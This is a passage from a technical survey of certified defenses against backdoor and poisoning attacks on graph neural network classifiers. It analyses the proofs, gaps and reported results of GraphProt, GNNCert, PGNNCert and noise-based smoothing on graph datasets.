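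The next table applies the formulas to a graph with $n=16$ and $s=3$, which roughly matches an average molecule in the AIDS dataset at the default sampling rate. A trigger is certifiable only if the chance is above 0.5, and even then the vote must be close to unanimous.

| Trigger nodes | Chance that a sample misses them all, existing nodes | Same chance, injected nodes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.824 | 0.834 |
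| 2 | 0.670 | 0.702 |
| 3 | 0.536 | 0.597 |
| 4 | 0.422 | 0.512 |
| 5 | 0.325 | 0.442 |
| 8 | 0.125 | 0.296 |

The certificate therefore covers up to three existing nodes or four injected ones. With two classes, the winning label must receive more than 96% of the vote in the first case and nearly 98% in the second. A thousand samples are enough to meet either threshold if they all vote for the same label.

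Larger graphs do not help, because at a sampling rate of 20%, $q$ is roughly $e^{-0.2r}$ whatever the graph's size, which falls below one half at the fourth trigger node. Neither condition certifies five trigger nodes for any graph with 15 or more nodes, however many samples the defender draws. Jia and colleagues proved that their bound is the best possible without assumptions about the base classifier, so a better formula is unlikely to raise the limit much.

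Lowering the sampling rate helps more here than with node pairs. Halving the rate roughly doubles the certified trigger size, whereas the node-pair method must cut the rate to about a quarter for the same gain. But the samples still become very small. Covering the 13-node trigger in a 63-node Twitter graph would limit each sample to two nodes.

### Differences between the proof and the algorithm

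The proof does not cover the filter. Both theorems assume that samples come from the original graph, but the algorithm samples from the nodes left after filtering, and an attacker can influence which nodes those are. For example, the filter might delete atoms 1 to 3 from a clean molecule, but the trigger could shift the clusters so that the filter deletes atoms 9 to 12 instead. Even samples without any trigger nodes would then come from a different set of atoms, and the GNN might label them differently, which the proof assumes cannot happen.

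A trigger that blends in could also make the filter harmful. If the filter deletes four clean nodes from a 16-node graph and leaves a five-node trigger intact, the trigger's share of the graph rises from 31% to 42%. *GraphProt* doesn't test an attack designed to mislead the filter or compare results with the filter switched off, so it isn't clear how much the filter contributes to accuracy or protection.

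Another problem is that the proof uses the same sample size $s$ for the clean and triggered graphs, but the algorithm sets $s$ to a fraction of the graph's nodes. If an attacker adds four nodes to a 16-node graph, the defender draws four nodes per sample instead of three. The chance that a sample contains no trigger nodes then falls from 0.51 to 0.41, which is too low for a certificate.

The theorems also assume sampling with replacement, whereas the description of GraphProt-R suggests that it samples distinct nodes. If it samples three distinct nodes, the chance of missing four injected nodes is 0.49, so the certificate would cover only three injected nodes.

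A defender can fix all of this by removing the filter, choosing a fixed $s$ and sampling with replacement. The defender must also recompute any feature that depends on edges, such as a node's degree, within each sample, for the same reason as in the node-pair method. The certificate then holds, but the defense differs slightly from the one in the main experiments.

The proof does not extend to GraphProt-T or GraphProt-TF, because their samples depend on a clustering of the graph that the trigger can change.

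### Noise-based smoothing as a comparison

GraphProt's experiments include a defense that adds noise to the graph instead of removing parts of it. The method, from *Certified Robustness of Graph Neural Networks against Adversarial Structural Perturbation* (Wang, Jia and colleagues, 2021), keeps the status of each node pair with probability $\beta$ and otherwise flips it, adding or deleting an edge. The smoothed classifier takes a majority vote over the predictions on many such noisy copies. Wang, Jia and colleagues designed it for attacks that add or delete edges at test time, not for backdoors.

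The proof works differently, because flipping can turn either graph into any other graph. A noisy copy could therefore have come from the clean graph or the attacked one, but one is usually more likely. If the two graphs differ in $k$ pairs, the likelihood ratio depends only on how many of those $k$ pairs in the copy match each graph. The proof assumes the worst case, in which the winning label's votes come from the copies that the attack makes rarest.

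For one changed pair, $\beta = 0.7$ and two classes, the calculation is short. The changed pair keeps its clean status in 70% of copies before the attack and in 30% after it. If the winning label has a share $p_A$ of at least 0.7, its share after the attack is at least

$$0.3 + (p_A - 0.7)\cdot\frac{0.7}{0.3}$$

This is above one half if $p_A$ is above about 0.79. By the same method, ten changed pairs require a share above 99%.

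On MUTAG, a set of 188 small molecules, Wang and colleagues used 50,000 noisy copies per graph and reached a certified accuracy of 0.45 for five and ten changed edges and 0.40 for fifteen. A budget of ten edges covers any rewiring among five existing nodes, which is more than GraphProt certifies at its default settings. But it doesn't cover changes to node features or the addition of new nodes.

The accuracy is also low. MUTAG has two classes, so a classifier that always outputs the more common one would be right on at least half of the dataset, and no trigger could change its output. The noise is heavy as well. In a molecule with 16 atoms and 16 bonds, $\beta = 0.7$ removes about five real bonds and adds about 31 false ones.

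### Results against three attacks

The *GraphProt* experiments used three attacks with five-node triggers: GTA, which uses a separate trigger for each graph; the basic subgraph attack; and a motif attack, which bases its trigger on small patterns that are common or rare in the data. The six datasets are AIDS, DHFR and NCI1 (molecules), ENZYMES and PROTEINS (proteins), and COLLAB. *GraphProt* tested GTA on three types of GNN and the other attacks only on a graph convolutional network. Each prediction used five votes.

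The paper reports that GTA's mean attack success rate was 19.7% under GraphProt and 37.9% under noise-based smoothing. GraphProt reduced accuracy on clean graphs by 5.3 percentage points, compared with 1.3 for smoothing.

Those averages combine the three versions of GraphProt. The table lists each version separately, using averages recalculated from the paper's results for each dataset. These differ slightly from the averages in the paper's text. For example, the GraphProt results against GTA average 18.2% when recalculated. All values are percentages, except those in the last column, which are percentage points.

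| | Success, GTA | Success, subgraph attack | Success, motif attack | Accuracy loss, GTA models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored model, no defense | 94 | 73 | 90 | 1.4 |
| Noise-based smoothing | 40 | 26 | 31 | 1.0 |
| GraphProt-R | 21 | 21 | 20 | 3.8 |
| GraphProt-T | 16 | 12 | 15 | 3.5 |
| GraphProt-TF | 17 | 19 | 18 | 6.4 |
| Untampered model, no defense | 16 | 6 | 8 | 0 |

GraphProt-T is the best version overall. It lowers GTA's success rate to that of an untampered model. For the other two attacks, the success rate stays 6 to 15 points above the untampered model's rate with all three versions, although some of that excess may come from ordinary errors on tiny samples. Every attack succeeds most often against GraphProt-R, the only version with a certificate.

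The comparison with noise is not entirely fair, because noise on the edges leaves every node's features in place. Each noisy copy therefore still contains the features that GTA wrote into its trigger nodes. The paper also doesn't report the noise level for this test. Light noise would explain why smoothing reduced accuracy so little and left so much of the backdoor working.

GraphProt performs much better against five-node triggers than its proof guarantees. In a 16-node graph, about 70% of samples with three distinct nodes contain at least one trigger node, and the proof assumes that all of these samples are misclassified. In practice, a single trigger node often seems too little to activate the backdoor. Only 21% of the samples contain two or more, the minimum for any edge of the trigger to survive.

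The same calculation fits the results for larger triggers. When the researchers varied GTA's trigger from one to ten nodes on the AIDS dataset, attack success rates rose sharply at about eight nodes, half the size of the average molecule. At that size, half of all three-node samples contain at least two trigger nodes, so the majority vote can easily go to the attacker's label. GraphProt-TF resisted these larger triggers best, perhaps because it also removes some of the trigger's features.

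The shape of the trigger made little difference. As the number of votes rose toward 22, the attack success rate on AIDS fell to about 19% for GraphProt-R, 14% for GraphProt-T and 6% for GraphProt-TF.

### Certified accuracy

Five votes are far too few for a certificate because, even if they are unanimous, they show at 99.9% confidence only that the winning label's true share is at least 25%. The researchers used 1,000 samples per graph for the certified results, which requires 200 times as many model queries, and the defender may have to pay for them.

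With GraphProt-R on a graph convolutional network, certified accuracy was 36.0% on AIDS and 24.1% on NCI1 at a sampling rate of about 20%, the best rate tested. It fell toward zero as the rate approached 60%. This drop follows from the formulas, because at 60% each sample from a 16-node graph takes nine draws and the certificate covers only one trigger node.

Both figures are hard to interpret because the paper does not state a trigger size for either. They probably do not describe protection against the five-node triggers used in the same experiments. The researchers calculated them with the condition for injected nodes. At this sampling rate, that condition can cover five nodes only in graphs with fewer than 15 nodes, where a sample has one or two nodes. GTA and the subgraph attack, as originally designed, alter existing nodes, and the correct condition for such attacks does not cover five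 nodes in a graph of any size.

Both figures are also below 50%. AIDS and NCI1 each have two classes, so always predicting the more common label would give a higher certified accuracy at every trigger size. *GraphProt* also reports accuracies of 56.4% on AIDS and 40.3% on NCI1 for triggered graphs that satisfy the condition for existing nodes. If the code contains the same error as the printed formula, neither of those two numbers has a valid proof.

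## Dividing graphs with a hash function and voting on the parts

The two certificates described so far rely on random samples, so the defender needs many copies of each graph and still gets a bound that holds only with 99.9% confidence. The defender can avoid both problems by cutting the test graph into a fixed set of parts, with each edge in exactly one part. A changed edge can then alter only one part, and the defender can count every vote instead of estimating the result.

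*GNNCert*, by Xia, Yang and colleagues (2024), applied this idea to graph classification. The method sorts the edges into $T_e$ groups and the node features into $T_n$ groups, then pairs every edge group with every feature group to make $T_e \times T_n$ parts. Changing an edge alters $T_n$ parts, and changing one node's features alters $T_e$ parts. With 30 edge groups and 30 feature groups, there are 900 parts, each change alters 30 votes, and a unanimous vote survives 15 changes. In *AGNNCert*, Li and Wang (2025) point out that the method cannot handle attackers who add new nodes.

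The federated-learning paper by Yang and colleagues pairs each edge group only with the feature group of the same number. Thirty groups of each kind then give 30 parts, and each change alters one vote. A unanimous vote still survives up to 15 changes, but the defender runs the model 30 times instead of 900.

### How the division works

A hash function turns a piece of text into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same text. Yang and colleagues use MD5, a common hash function whose output is a 128-bit number. To classify a test graph with $T$ parts, the defender goes through these steps:

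1. Write each node's index as text, hash it, and take the remainder after dividing by $T$. The result says which part keeps the node's features. In every other part, that node's features are zero.
2. Do the same for each edge, using the joined indices of its two endpoints with the smaller index first.
3. Build the $T$ parts. Each has all the nodes of the graph, but only the edges and features assigned to it.
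4. Ask the model for a label for each part and output the most frequent one. In a tie, the label with the lower number wins.

The hash uses only the indices, so node 7's features always go to the same part, regardless of their values or node 7's connections. Yang and colleagues stress that the function must not depend on the graph's edges or features. If it did, an attacker could move all of a node's edges to other parts by changing that node's features.

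As with the randomized certificates, the defender must recompute node degrees within each part. Otherwise, one new edge could change three votes, one from its own part and two from the parts that hold its endpoints' features.

### The certified size

Suppose $T_y$ parts vote for the winning label $y$ and $T_z$ parts vote for the runner-up $z$. If the attacker makes $m$ changes, at most $m$ parts differ from before. In the worst case, each of them switches its vote from $y$ to $z$, so the lead shrinks by two per change. Label $y$ still wins if $T_y - m > T_z + m$, or if the two sides are equal and $y$ has the lower number. The largest $m$ that satisfies this is

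$$m^* = \left\lfloor \frac{T_y - T_z + \mathbb{1}(y<z) - 1}{2} \right\rfloor$$

where $\mathbb{1}(y<z)$ is 1 if $y$ comes before $z$ in the numbering and 0 otherwise.

In the Bitcoin dataset, "illicit" is label 0 and "licit" is label 1. Suppose 24 of 30 parts vote "illicit" and 6 vote "licit". Then

$$m^* = \left\lfloor \frac{24 - 6 + 1 - 1}{2} \right\rfloor = 9$$

If the vote is 24–6 for "illicit", the certified size is 9. Nine changes could bring the vote to 15–15, but ties go to "illicit", so changing the label would take a tenth, which could make the vote 14–16. If the 24–6 vote had favored "licit", the certified size would be 8, because a ninth change could create a tie and change the label.

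The guarantee is certain because it relies on no estimates. The hash produces the same parts every time, the model gives an unchanged part the same label as before, and the defender knows all $T$ votes.

Yang and colleagues also prove that the bound is tight. Suppose the attacker makes $m^*+1$ changes, each in a different part that voted for $y$. A model could produce exactly the observed votes on the clean parts but predict $z$ on every altered one, and $y$ would then lose. No formula that uses only the observed votes can exclude this case, so none can certify more than $m^*$ changes. Real triggers will usually do less damage, because several of their edges may fall in the same part and an altered part may well keep its label.

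The budget $m$ counts changed edges plus nodes with changed features. A trigger that changes the edges among $t$ nodes and the features of those nodes can use up to $t(t-1)/2 + t$ changes, which is 10 for four nodes, 15 for five and 21 for six. Yang and colleagues use "size 20" to mean 20 edges and nodes in total. A budget of 20 covers every five-node trigger but not every six-node one.

The budget doesn't cover added nodes. Each part keeps all the nodes of the graph, so an added node appears in every part and could change every vote if the classifier pools all the nodes.

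### Results on a backdoored model

The model in these experiments is a graph isomorphism network that 40 clients train together. A fifth of the clients are malicious and add triggers to half of their training graphs. They train a small network to choose where in each graph the trigger goes and what it looks like. The defender divides graphs only after the model is trained. The proof does not rely on federated training, so this is a fixed-model certificate that works for any trained graph classifier.

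On Bitcoin, the model's accuracy without an attack or a defense is 73%. Increasing the number of parts from 30 to 50 raises certified accuracy at 13 changes from 44% to 58%, and the largest certified size for any graph from 13 to 23.

These figures compare well with those of the randomized certificates. But the two classes in the Bitcoin test set are equally large, so a classifier that labels every graph "illicit" would have a certified accuracy of about 50% at every budget. The 44% is below that level and the 58% is a little above it, although with 100 test graphs the sampling error is about five percentage points.

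The graphs are also very small for so many parts. They have 14.6 nodes and 14.2 edges on average, so if the hash is equally likely to put each of these in any part, about 38% of 30 parts contain no edges and no features. The model's only input from such an empty part is the number of nodes, so it must give all the empty parts of a graph the same label. With 50 parts, about 56% are empty, so their votes alone can decide the result.

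The 30-part result fits this explanation. The certified size is exactly 13 for 44% of the graphs, which means votes of 28–2 or 29–1. Votes that lopsided are easier to explain if the model can't distinguish most parts than if it can detect fraud from an average of half an edge per part. Cutting a small graph into more parts can therefore raise the certified size even when each part gives the model less information. *AuditVotes* (2025) describes the same trade-off between accuracy and robustness for GNNCert and AGNNCert.

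On MUTAG and PROTEINS, certified accuracy was far below normal accuracy. The model had trained only on whole graphs, so Yang and colleagues fine-tuned it on parts as well. Each honest client divided each training graph into 10, 20, 30, 40 and then 50 parts, kept one part from each division, and gave it the original graph's label.

This raised certified accuracy considerably on Bitcoin, MUTAG and PROTEINS, whose graphs average between 14 and 70 edges. It lowered certified accuracy on DD (proteins), COLLAB and RDT-M5K (Reddit discussions), whose graphs average between 228 and 2,337 edges. Yang and colleagues suggest that one network struggles to associate both a large, dense graph and its tiny, sparse parts with the same label.

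If that is right, a network trained only on parts might do better. Zhang and colleagues got good results by training on thinned copies of Twitter graphs with about 1,000 edges, but each copy kept a tenth of the graph, not a thirtieth or a fiftieth.

### What a certified backdoor accuracy of zero means

Yang and colleagues also report a "certified backdoor accuracy" of 0 on all six datasets, for every number of parts and every trigger size they tried. Backdoor accuracy here means attack success. They took triggered test graphs that the undefended model had assigned the target label, divided each one into parts, and counted how many graphs still received that label.

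The count is exact for those graphs but doesn't cover other triggers, so "certified" is a weaker claim here than in "certified accuracy". The attack's triggers were also optimized against the undivided model. An attacker who knows the hash function can work out which part each edge goes to, and could look for triggers that win the vote on more parts.

On the two-class datasets, a score of 0 may not show that the vote is unaffected by the trigger. The target label on Bitcoin was "licit", so a vote that returned "illicit" for nearly every graph would also score 0. The results on COLLAB and RDT-M5K, which have three and five classes, are more convincing. There, the vote gave the true label to 96% and 92% of the divided triggered graphs. A vote that always gave the same answer could not reach those rates if the triggered graphs came from several classes.

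### PGNNCert: a separate classifier for each part

PGNNCert, the defense that Li describes, moves the division into training. It gives a training-set certificate and works as follows for graph classification:

1. Divide every training graph into $S$ parts with a hash of the node indices.
2. Collect part 1 of every graph into training set 1, part 2 into training set 2, and so on. Every part keeps the label of its original graph.
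3. Train a separate GNN on each of the $S$ training sets.
4. Divide the test graph in the same way, let classifier 1 label part 1, classifier 2 label part 2, and so on, and output the most frequent label.

For node classification there is one large training graph, and the classifiers vote on the label of a node.

A changed edge in a training graph alters one training set and therefore one classifier. The other classifiers stay the same if training is deterministic, so the defender must fix the random seeds. The rest of the argument is the same as at test time. Let $P$ be the value of the formula for $m^*$, computed from the votes of the $S$ classifiers. The predicted label stays the same as long as poisoning alters at most $P$ classifiers.

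Li uses two ways of dividing a graph, both taken from Li and Wang, whose AGNNCert is a test-time certificate with a single classifier.

**Edge-centric division** assigns each edge to one part but keeps every node and all its features in every part. A node's features can influence other nodes only in parts where the node has an edge, because a node without edges sends no messages. Changing the features of a node with four edges can therefore affect other nodes in at most four parts. In graph classification, isolated nodes would still enter the pooled vector, so PGNNCert deletes them from each part.

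The weakness of this division is that each edge of a new node counts separately against the budget. An attacker who adds one node with 100 edges can affect up to 100 classifiers.

**Node-centric division** avoids this by treating each edge as two arrows, one in each direction. It assigns all the arrows leaving a node to the part given by the hash of that node's index. Each node therefore sends messages in only one part, so a new node can alter only one classifier, however many edges it has. The drawback is that the two arrows of an ordinary edge may lie in different parts.

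For graph classification, node-centric division keeps only the assigned nodes in each part and drops edges between parts, so changing any edge affects at most one part. To make up for the lost connections, the method adds a blank node to each part, with a directed edge to it from every other node in that part.

The table shows how many classifiers each change to the training data can alter.

| Change | Edge-centric | Node-centric, node classification | Node-centric, graph classification |
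|---|---|---|---|
| Add or delete an edge | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Add or delete a node with $d$ edges | $d$ | 1 | 1 |
| Change the features of a node with $d$ edges | $d$ | 1 | 1 |

The last row has an exception in node classification, where every classifier trains on all the labeled nodes, including their features. If the attacker changes the features of a labeled node, all $S$ classifiers can change. Li's proof considers only the effect on other nodes. The threat model forbids adding or deleting labeled nodes but does not forbid changing their features. Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* and conclude that PGNNCert certifies feature changes only in graph classification.

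### PGNNCert's results

By default, Li uses 50 parts for node classification and 60 for graph classification. The formula then gives a maximum of 25 and 30 certified changes, respectively, when the vote is unanimous.

Without an attack, the defense lowers accuracy only slightly on most datasets. With graph convolutional networks, accuracy on the citation graph Cora-ML falls from 73% to 68% under both divisions. On DD, it falls from 80% to 79% with edge-centric division and to 77% with node-centric division. The largest drop is on AIDS, from 99% to 88% with edge-centric division, though node-centric division reaches 96%. The defender has to train 50 or 60 networks instead of one, but can train them in parallel.

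For graph classification, Li compares PGNNCert with bagging, Jia and colleagues' method of training each model on a random sample of the training set. The table gives certified accuracy when the attacker changes edges in the training graphs.

| Dataset and method | No changes | 5 edges | 10 edges | 15 edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROTEINS, bagging | 0.756 | 0.205 | 0 | 0 |
| PROTEINS, edge-centric | 0.744 | 0.518 | 0.260 | 0 |
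| PROTEINS, node-centric | 0.778 | 0.474 | 0.102 | 0 |
| DD, bagging | 0.785 | 0.311 | 0 | 0 |
| DD, edge-centric | 0.792 | 0.578 | 0.330 | 0.063 |
| DD, node-centric | 0.771 | 0.344 | 0.006 | 0 |

PGNNCert is clearly better than bagging here, but the budgets are tiny. Each budget covers changes to the whole training set, which has over 500 graphs for PROTEINS. With ten edges, an attacker can put a three-node trigger into only three of them. About 60% of PROTEINS graphs belong to the larger class, so a classifier that always chose that class would have a higher certified accuracy than PGNNCert at budgets of five or more edges.

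A test on CIFAR-10 gives a better idea of what the method can do, because with ten classes constant guessing scores only about 10%. Li used an existing version of the dataset in which each photograph is a graph whose nodes are small patches of similar pixels. Edge-centric division had an accuracy of 59.6% without changes and a certified accuracy of 48.2% for three changed edges, so the classifiers were using the graphs. For five changed edges, certified accuracy fell to 10.7%.

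For node classification, Li also tested the method against Metattack, a poisoning attack that tries to lower the accuracy of the whole model. With 60 parts on Cora-ML, certified accuracy at 25 changes was 58.8%. Metattack made 40 changes and lowered the actual accuracy only from 67.5% to 66.1%. The method therefore did much better against this attack than its proof guarantees. However, Metattack does not plant a backdoor and was not designed to beat a vote.

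### A network that ignores the edges

A simple alternative to all these edge certificates for node classification is an ordinary neural network that reads only a node's own features. Changing the edges cannot affect its predictions, so its certified accuracy is the same for every edge budget. Gosch and colleagues found that such a network is 74% accurate on Cora-ML, while a graph convolutional network reaches 79%. An edge certificate is therefore useful on Cora-ML only if its certified accuracy is above 74%.

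They ran PGNNCert's code with node-centric division and 60 parts, and its certified accuracy was below that of the edge-blind network on every dataset they tested. A defender worried only about attacks on edges would have done better to use the edge-blind network.

This is because the parts contain too few edges. Gosch and colleagues' version of Cora-ML has 2,810 nodes and 7,981 edges. Dividing the edges among 60 parts leaves about 133 in each, which can touch at most 266 nodes. More than 90% of the nodes in a typical part therefore have no neighbors, and the GNN has to label them from their own features alone.

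The same reasoning applies to Li and Wang's test-time results. They report a certified node accuracy of about 70% for 200 changes, which requires at least 400 parts. Under edge-centric division, a node with six neighbors has edges in at most six of those parts, so nearly all the votes are based only on its own features.

Gosch and colleagues try to make up for the edges that the division removed. For each part, they train a GNN, add edges between nodes that it confidently places in the same class, and train a second GNN on the denser graph. The added edges depend only on that part, so a changed edge still affects only one vote. With 800 parts, this raised certified accuracy on Cora-ML and PubMed above that of the edge-blind network for a range of budgets. The method relies on linked nodes usually having the same class. In tests on artificial graphs, it began to help when about 60% of edges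 linked nodes of the same class.

### Whether PGNNCert covers backdoors

PGNNCert's proof covers changes to the training data, but not a trigger in the test graph. The proof keeps the test graph fixed and lets only the trained weights differ, although the wording of Li's final theorem could suggest that the test graph may change too.

For graph classification, the proof is easy to extend to a joint certificate against poisoning and triggers, though Li does not state one. Each vote depends on one classifier and one part of the test graph, so if poisoning alters at most $p$ classifiers and the trigger alters at most $r$ parts, at most $p+r$ votes can change. The label is safe if $p + r \le P$. This certificate would hold only if the attacker does not change the training labels.

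Changed labels are a much bigger problem. Every part of a training graph carries the graph's label, so relabeling one graph changes an example in all $S$ training sets and can change every classifier's vote. Li does not discuss this case, but it follows directly from the algorithm. The same problem arises in node classification, where every classifier trains on all the labels. Gosch and colleagues also note that PGNNCert has no certificate for flipped labels. PGNNCert therefore does not cover the basic subgraph attack or any other dirty-label backdoor, even when the attacker poisons only one graph.

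The extended certificate applies to a clean-label version of the subgraph attack, but the budget it needs is very large. The Bitcoin training set in Yang and colleagues' experiments has 438 graphs, so an attacker who poisons 5% of them poisons 22. A three-node trigger can change three edges in each, for a total of up to 66 changes. The winning label then needs a lead of about 132 votes to withstand the poisoning alone, and about 138 once the trigger in the test graph is counted.

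The defender would therefore need at least 138 parts and a unanimous vote. An average Bitcoin graph has 14 edges, so at least 124 of the 138 parts would be empty. The certificate might still be valid, but the classifiers could hardly distinguish one transaction graph from another.

An attack will often alter fewer classifiers than this count allows. The hash depends only on node indices, so a trigger placed on nodes 1, 2 and 3 of every graph would change the same three parts each time. But the certificate must also cover an attacker who spreads the triggers out. With 60 parts, 66 changed edges in random positions would affect about 40 classifiers, while even a unanimous vote can withstand the loss of at most 30.

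In principle, a defender could deal with relabeling by sorting whole training graphs into groups before dividing them into parts, then training one classifier for each combination of group and part. A poisoned graph would affect only the classifiers of its own group, even if the attacker relabeled it. The trigger in the test graph would affect only the votes on the parts it changed.

The numbers are discouraging for Bitcoin, though. With 78 groups and 10 parts, there are 780 classifiers. If 22 poisoned graphs corrupt 22 groups and the trigger corrupts three parts, $56 \times 7 = 392$ classifiers remain unaffected, just over half. Even then, the vote must be unanimous before the attack, and each classifier would have trained on only one tenth of each of five or six graphs.

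Gosch and colleagues divide the labels into parts for node classification. Their certificate can count changed labels and changed edges in one budget, including edges at the test node, since that node belongs to the same graph. Because each part has few labels, each classifier also trains on labels it has predicted from its own part. Without this step, dividing the labels of Cora-ML into 80 parts cut accuracy to about 40%, while with it accuracy was generally between 70% and 80%.

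Covering changes to labels and edges together is harder. On the smaller citation graphs, Gosch and colleagues could use only about 10 parts, which left hardly any certified accuracy against even one change. On PubMed, which has nearly 20,000 nodes, they could use 200 or more parts and got useful guarantees. But these guarantees don't cover new nodes or changed features, so they don't apply to Dai and colleagues' attack, which attaches trigger nodes.

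### The dependence on node numbering

A GNN gives the same output however the nodes of a graph are numbered, but a hash of node indices depends on the numbering. If the same molecule is given with its atoms listed in a different order, the hash assigns its bonds to different parts and the vote may change, even though the reordering counts as zero changes under the certificate.

The proofs therefore hold only if the attacker cannot renumber the nodes. This assumption is reasonable when the index is a permanent account number, but not when a stranger uploads a graph as a file. The defender must also give every new node an unused number and leave a gap where a node is deleted. Otherwise, one insertion at the start of the list would shift every index after it.

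How nodes are numbered also affects what PGNNCert's classifiers can learn. Atom 5 in one molecule usually doesn't correspond to atom 5 in another, so each classifier trains on more or less arbitrary fragments. Li tried several hash functions and found almost the same certified accuracy with each. This suggests that the choice of hash matters little, but Li did not vary the order of the nodes.

Gosch and colleagues avoid the problem by hashing the features of an edge's two endpoints instead of their indices. They add the hashes for both orders of the endpoints, so the numbering of the nodes no longer matters. This is safe only because their attacker cannot change features. Otherwise, changing one node's features might move all its edges to other parts, as Yang and colleagues warn.

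Hashing features also requires features that differ between nodes. Each paper in Cora-ML has 2,879 features, so few papers look the same. In a molecule where the only feature is the type of atom, the hash would put every carbon–carbon bond in the same part.

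## Adding noise to both the training graphs and the test graph

PGNNCert keeps training deterministic so that a poisoned edge affects only a few of its classifiers. Another way to defend against poisoned training data is to make training random. The defender adds noise to the training graphs, trains a model on them, adds noise to the test graph and records the label the model predicts. The defender repeats this many times with fresh noise and outputs the most frequent label.

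Voting works as in the earlier randomized certificates, except that each vote also depends on the training data. Training and prediction together form one function $f(D, x)$ of the whole training dataset $D$ and the test graph $x$. If an attacker changes a small part of this combined input and the noise mostly hides the change, the vote totals can't change much. The same argument covers changes to $D$ and to $x$, so the certificate is joint. However, each vote requires training a new model.

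### Three earlier certificates for images

The idea comes from image classification. In *On Certifying Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020), Wang, Cao and colleagues treated all training pixels, all training labels and the pixels of the test image as one list. They kept each entry with probability 0.9 and otherwise changed it at random. They trained 10,000 small networks, each on a noisy version of the same 100 images of the digits 1 and 7. Certified accuracy was 36% for two changed entries.

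Two entries are too few to cover even the smallest dirty-label backdoor, because a one-pixel trigger in one relabeled training image takes three changes: the training pixel, the training label and the test pixel. A classifier that always answers "1" would also have a certified accuracy of about 50%. Wang, Cao and colleagues concluded that the approach was feasible in theory but had limited effectiveness.

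Weber, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *RAB*, added Gaussian noise to the training images and left the labels alone. If the attacker plants the same trigger $\delta$ in $r$ training images, their guarantee holds when

$$2\sqrt{r}\,\|\delta\|_2 < \sigma\,\big[\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big]$$

Here $\|\delta\|_2$ is the trigger's overall magnitude, $\sigma$ is the noise level, $p_A$ and $p_B$ are bounds on the vote shares of the top two labels, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. Planting the trigger in four times as many images halves the trigger magnitude the guarantee covers.

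RAB's most general theorem allows changes to both the training data and the test image. The guarantee above covers only changes to the training data, because it compares two models, one trained with the triggers and one without, on the same triggered image. If a trigger fools even a cleanly trained network, as it often did on COLLAB, this guarantee can hold while the attack still succeeds.

*BagFlip* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2022) combined random flips with bagging, which keeps most poisoned examples out of any one model's training sample. In distinguishing the digits 0 and 1, BagFlip had a certified accuracy of 96.5% against one-pixel triggers in 1.5% of the training images, while RAB's was zero. On ten-class CIFAR-10 and on EMBER, a malware dataset, BagFlip's certified sizes against backdoors were close to zero.

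| Method | Noise in the training data | Noise in the test input | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Cao and colleagues | Random flips of pixels and labels | Random flips of pixels | Joint |
| Weber and colleagues | Gaussian noise on pixels | A fixed shift for each model, to match the training noise | Training-set |
| BagFlip | Random samples, with flips of features and optionally labels | Random flips of features | Joint |
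| Kato and colleagues | Random samples, with flips of edges | Random flips of edges | Joint |

*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) gives a general way to combine different kinds of randomness in training and prediction. It tests this on images (handwritten digits and CIFAR-10), but not on graphs.

### The graph version

Kato and colleagues adapted BagFlip to graph classification. Their defense works as follows:

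1. Draw 50 training graphs at random, without repeats.
2. Go through the node pairs of each graph. If a pair has no edge, leave it that way with probability $\beta_0$ and otherwise add an edge. If it has an edge, keep the edge with probability $\beta_1$ and otherwise delete it.
3. Train a small graph convolutional network on the 50 noisy graphs, with their original node features and labels.
4. Repeat until there are 1,000 networks.
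5. For each network, make a fresh noisy copy of the test graph and record the predicted label. Output the most frequent label.

Clopper-Pearson bounds then give a lower limit on the winning label's share of the vote and an upper limit on the runner-up's.

BagFlip would use the same probability for pairs of nodes with and without an edge, which suits images better than molecules. With $\beta_0 = \beta_1 = 0.6$, a molecule with 16 atoms and 16 bonds loses about 6 real bonds and gains about 42 false ones. Separate probabilities let the defender choose how many edges to add and how many to delete.

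The certificate covers an attacker who poisons up to $p$ training graphs, changing up to $\delta$ node pairs in each, and changes up to $\delta$ node pairs in the test graph. The triggers can differ from graph to graph. With $\delta = 10$, the certificate covers any rewiring among five existing nodes.

### The likelihood-ratio argument

As with the noise-based smoothing of Wang, Jia and colleagues, the proof assumes the worst case, in which the winning votes came from the noisy copies that the attack makes rarest. This step uses the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a statistical result on the best way to distinguish two probability distributions.

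Suppose the attacker adds one edge to the test graph and changes nothing else. Let $\beta_0 = 0.8$ and $\beta_1 = 0.3$, the values that Kato and colleagues use for MUTAG.

| What the noisy copy shows at that pair | Chance before the attack | Chance after the attack | Ratio, before to after |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edge | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1.14 |
| Edge | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.67 |

Suppose the winning label has 70% of the vote before the attack. The attack makes copies without the edge rarer, so the worst case is that all the label's votes come from those copies. Its share then falls to $0.7 \times 0.7/0.8 \approx 0.61$, which is still enough to win when there are two classes.

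Poisoned training data enter the calculation in the same way. Suppose the attacker also adds an edge to one training graph, and that graph is in every sample of 50. Two pairs now differ. Before the attack, neither shows an edge in 64% of cases, one does in 32% and both do in 4%. After it, the chances are 49%, 42% and 9%. In the worst case, the winning votes come from all of the first group and from a small part of the second, so the label's share is

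$$0.49 + (0.70 - 0.64)\cdot\frac{0.42}{0.32} \approx 0.57$$

The label survives up to four changed pairs, which leave it with 53%, and could lose at five.

In reality, the number of poisoned graphs varies from one sample to the next. If $p$ of the $n$ training graphs are poisoned, the chance that a sample of 50 contains exactly $c$ of them is

$$\binom{p}{c}\binom{n-p}{50-c}\Big/\binom{n}{50}$$

Such a sample, together with the test graph, contains up to $(c+1)\delta$ changed pairs. The full proof sorts all outcomes by $c$ and by how many changed pairs still show their original value, then adds them in order of likelihood ratio until their total probability reaches the winning share. Unchanged pairs have the same probabilities before and after the attack, so they cancel and the calculation doesn't depend on graph size. BagFlip's calculation uses the number of features, so it would have to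 be repeated for every graph size.

Sampling adds little protection on a small dataset, so nearly all the protection has to come from the noise on the edges. MUTAG has about 150 training graphs, and each sample contains a third of them. If ten training graphs are poisoned, only about 1.5% of the samples contain no poisoned graphs, and the average sample contains more than three.

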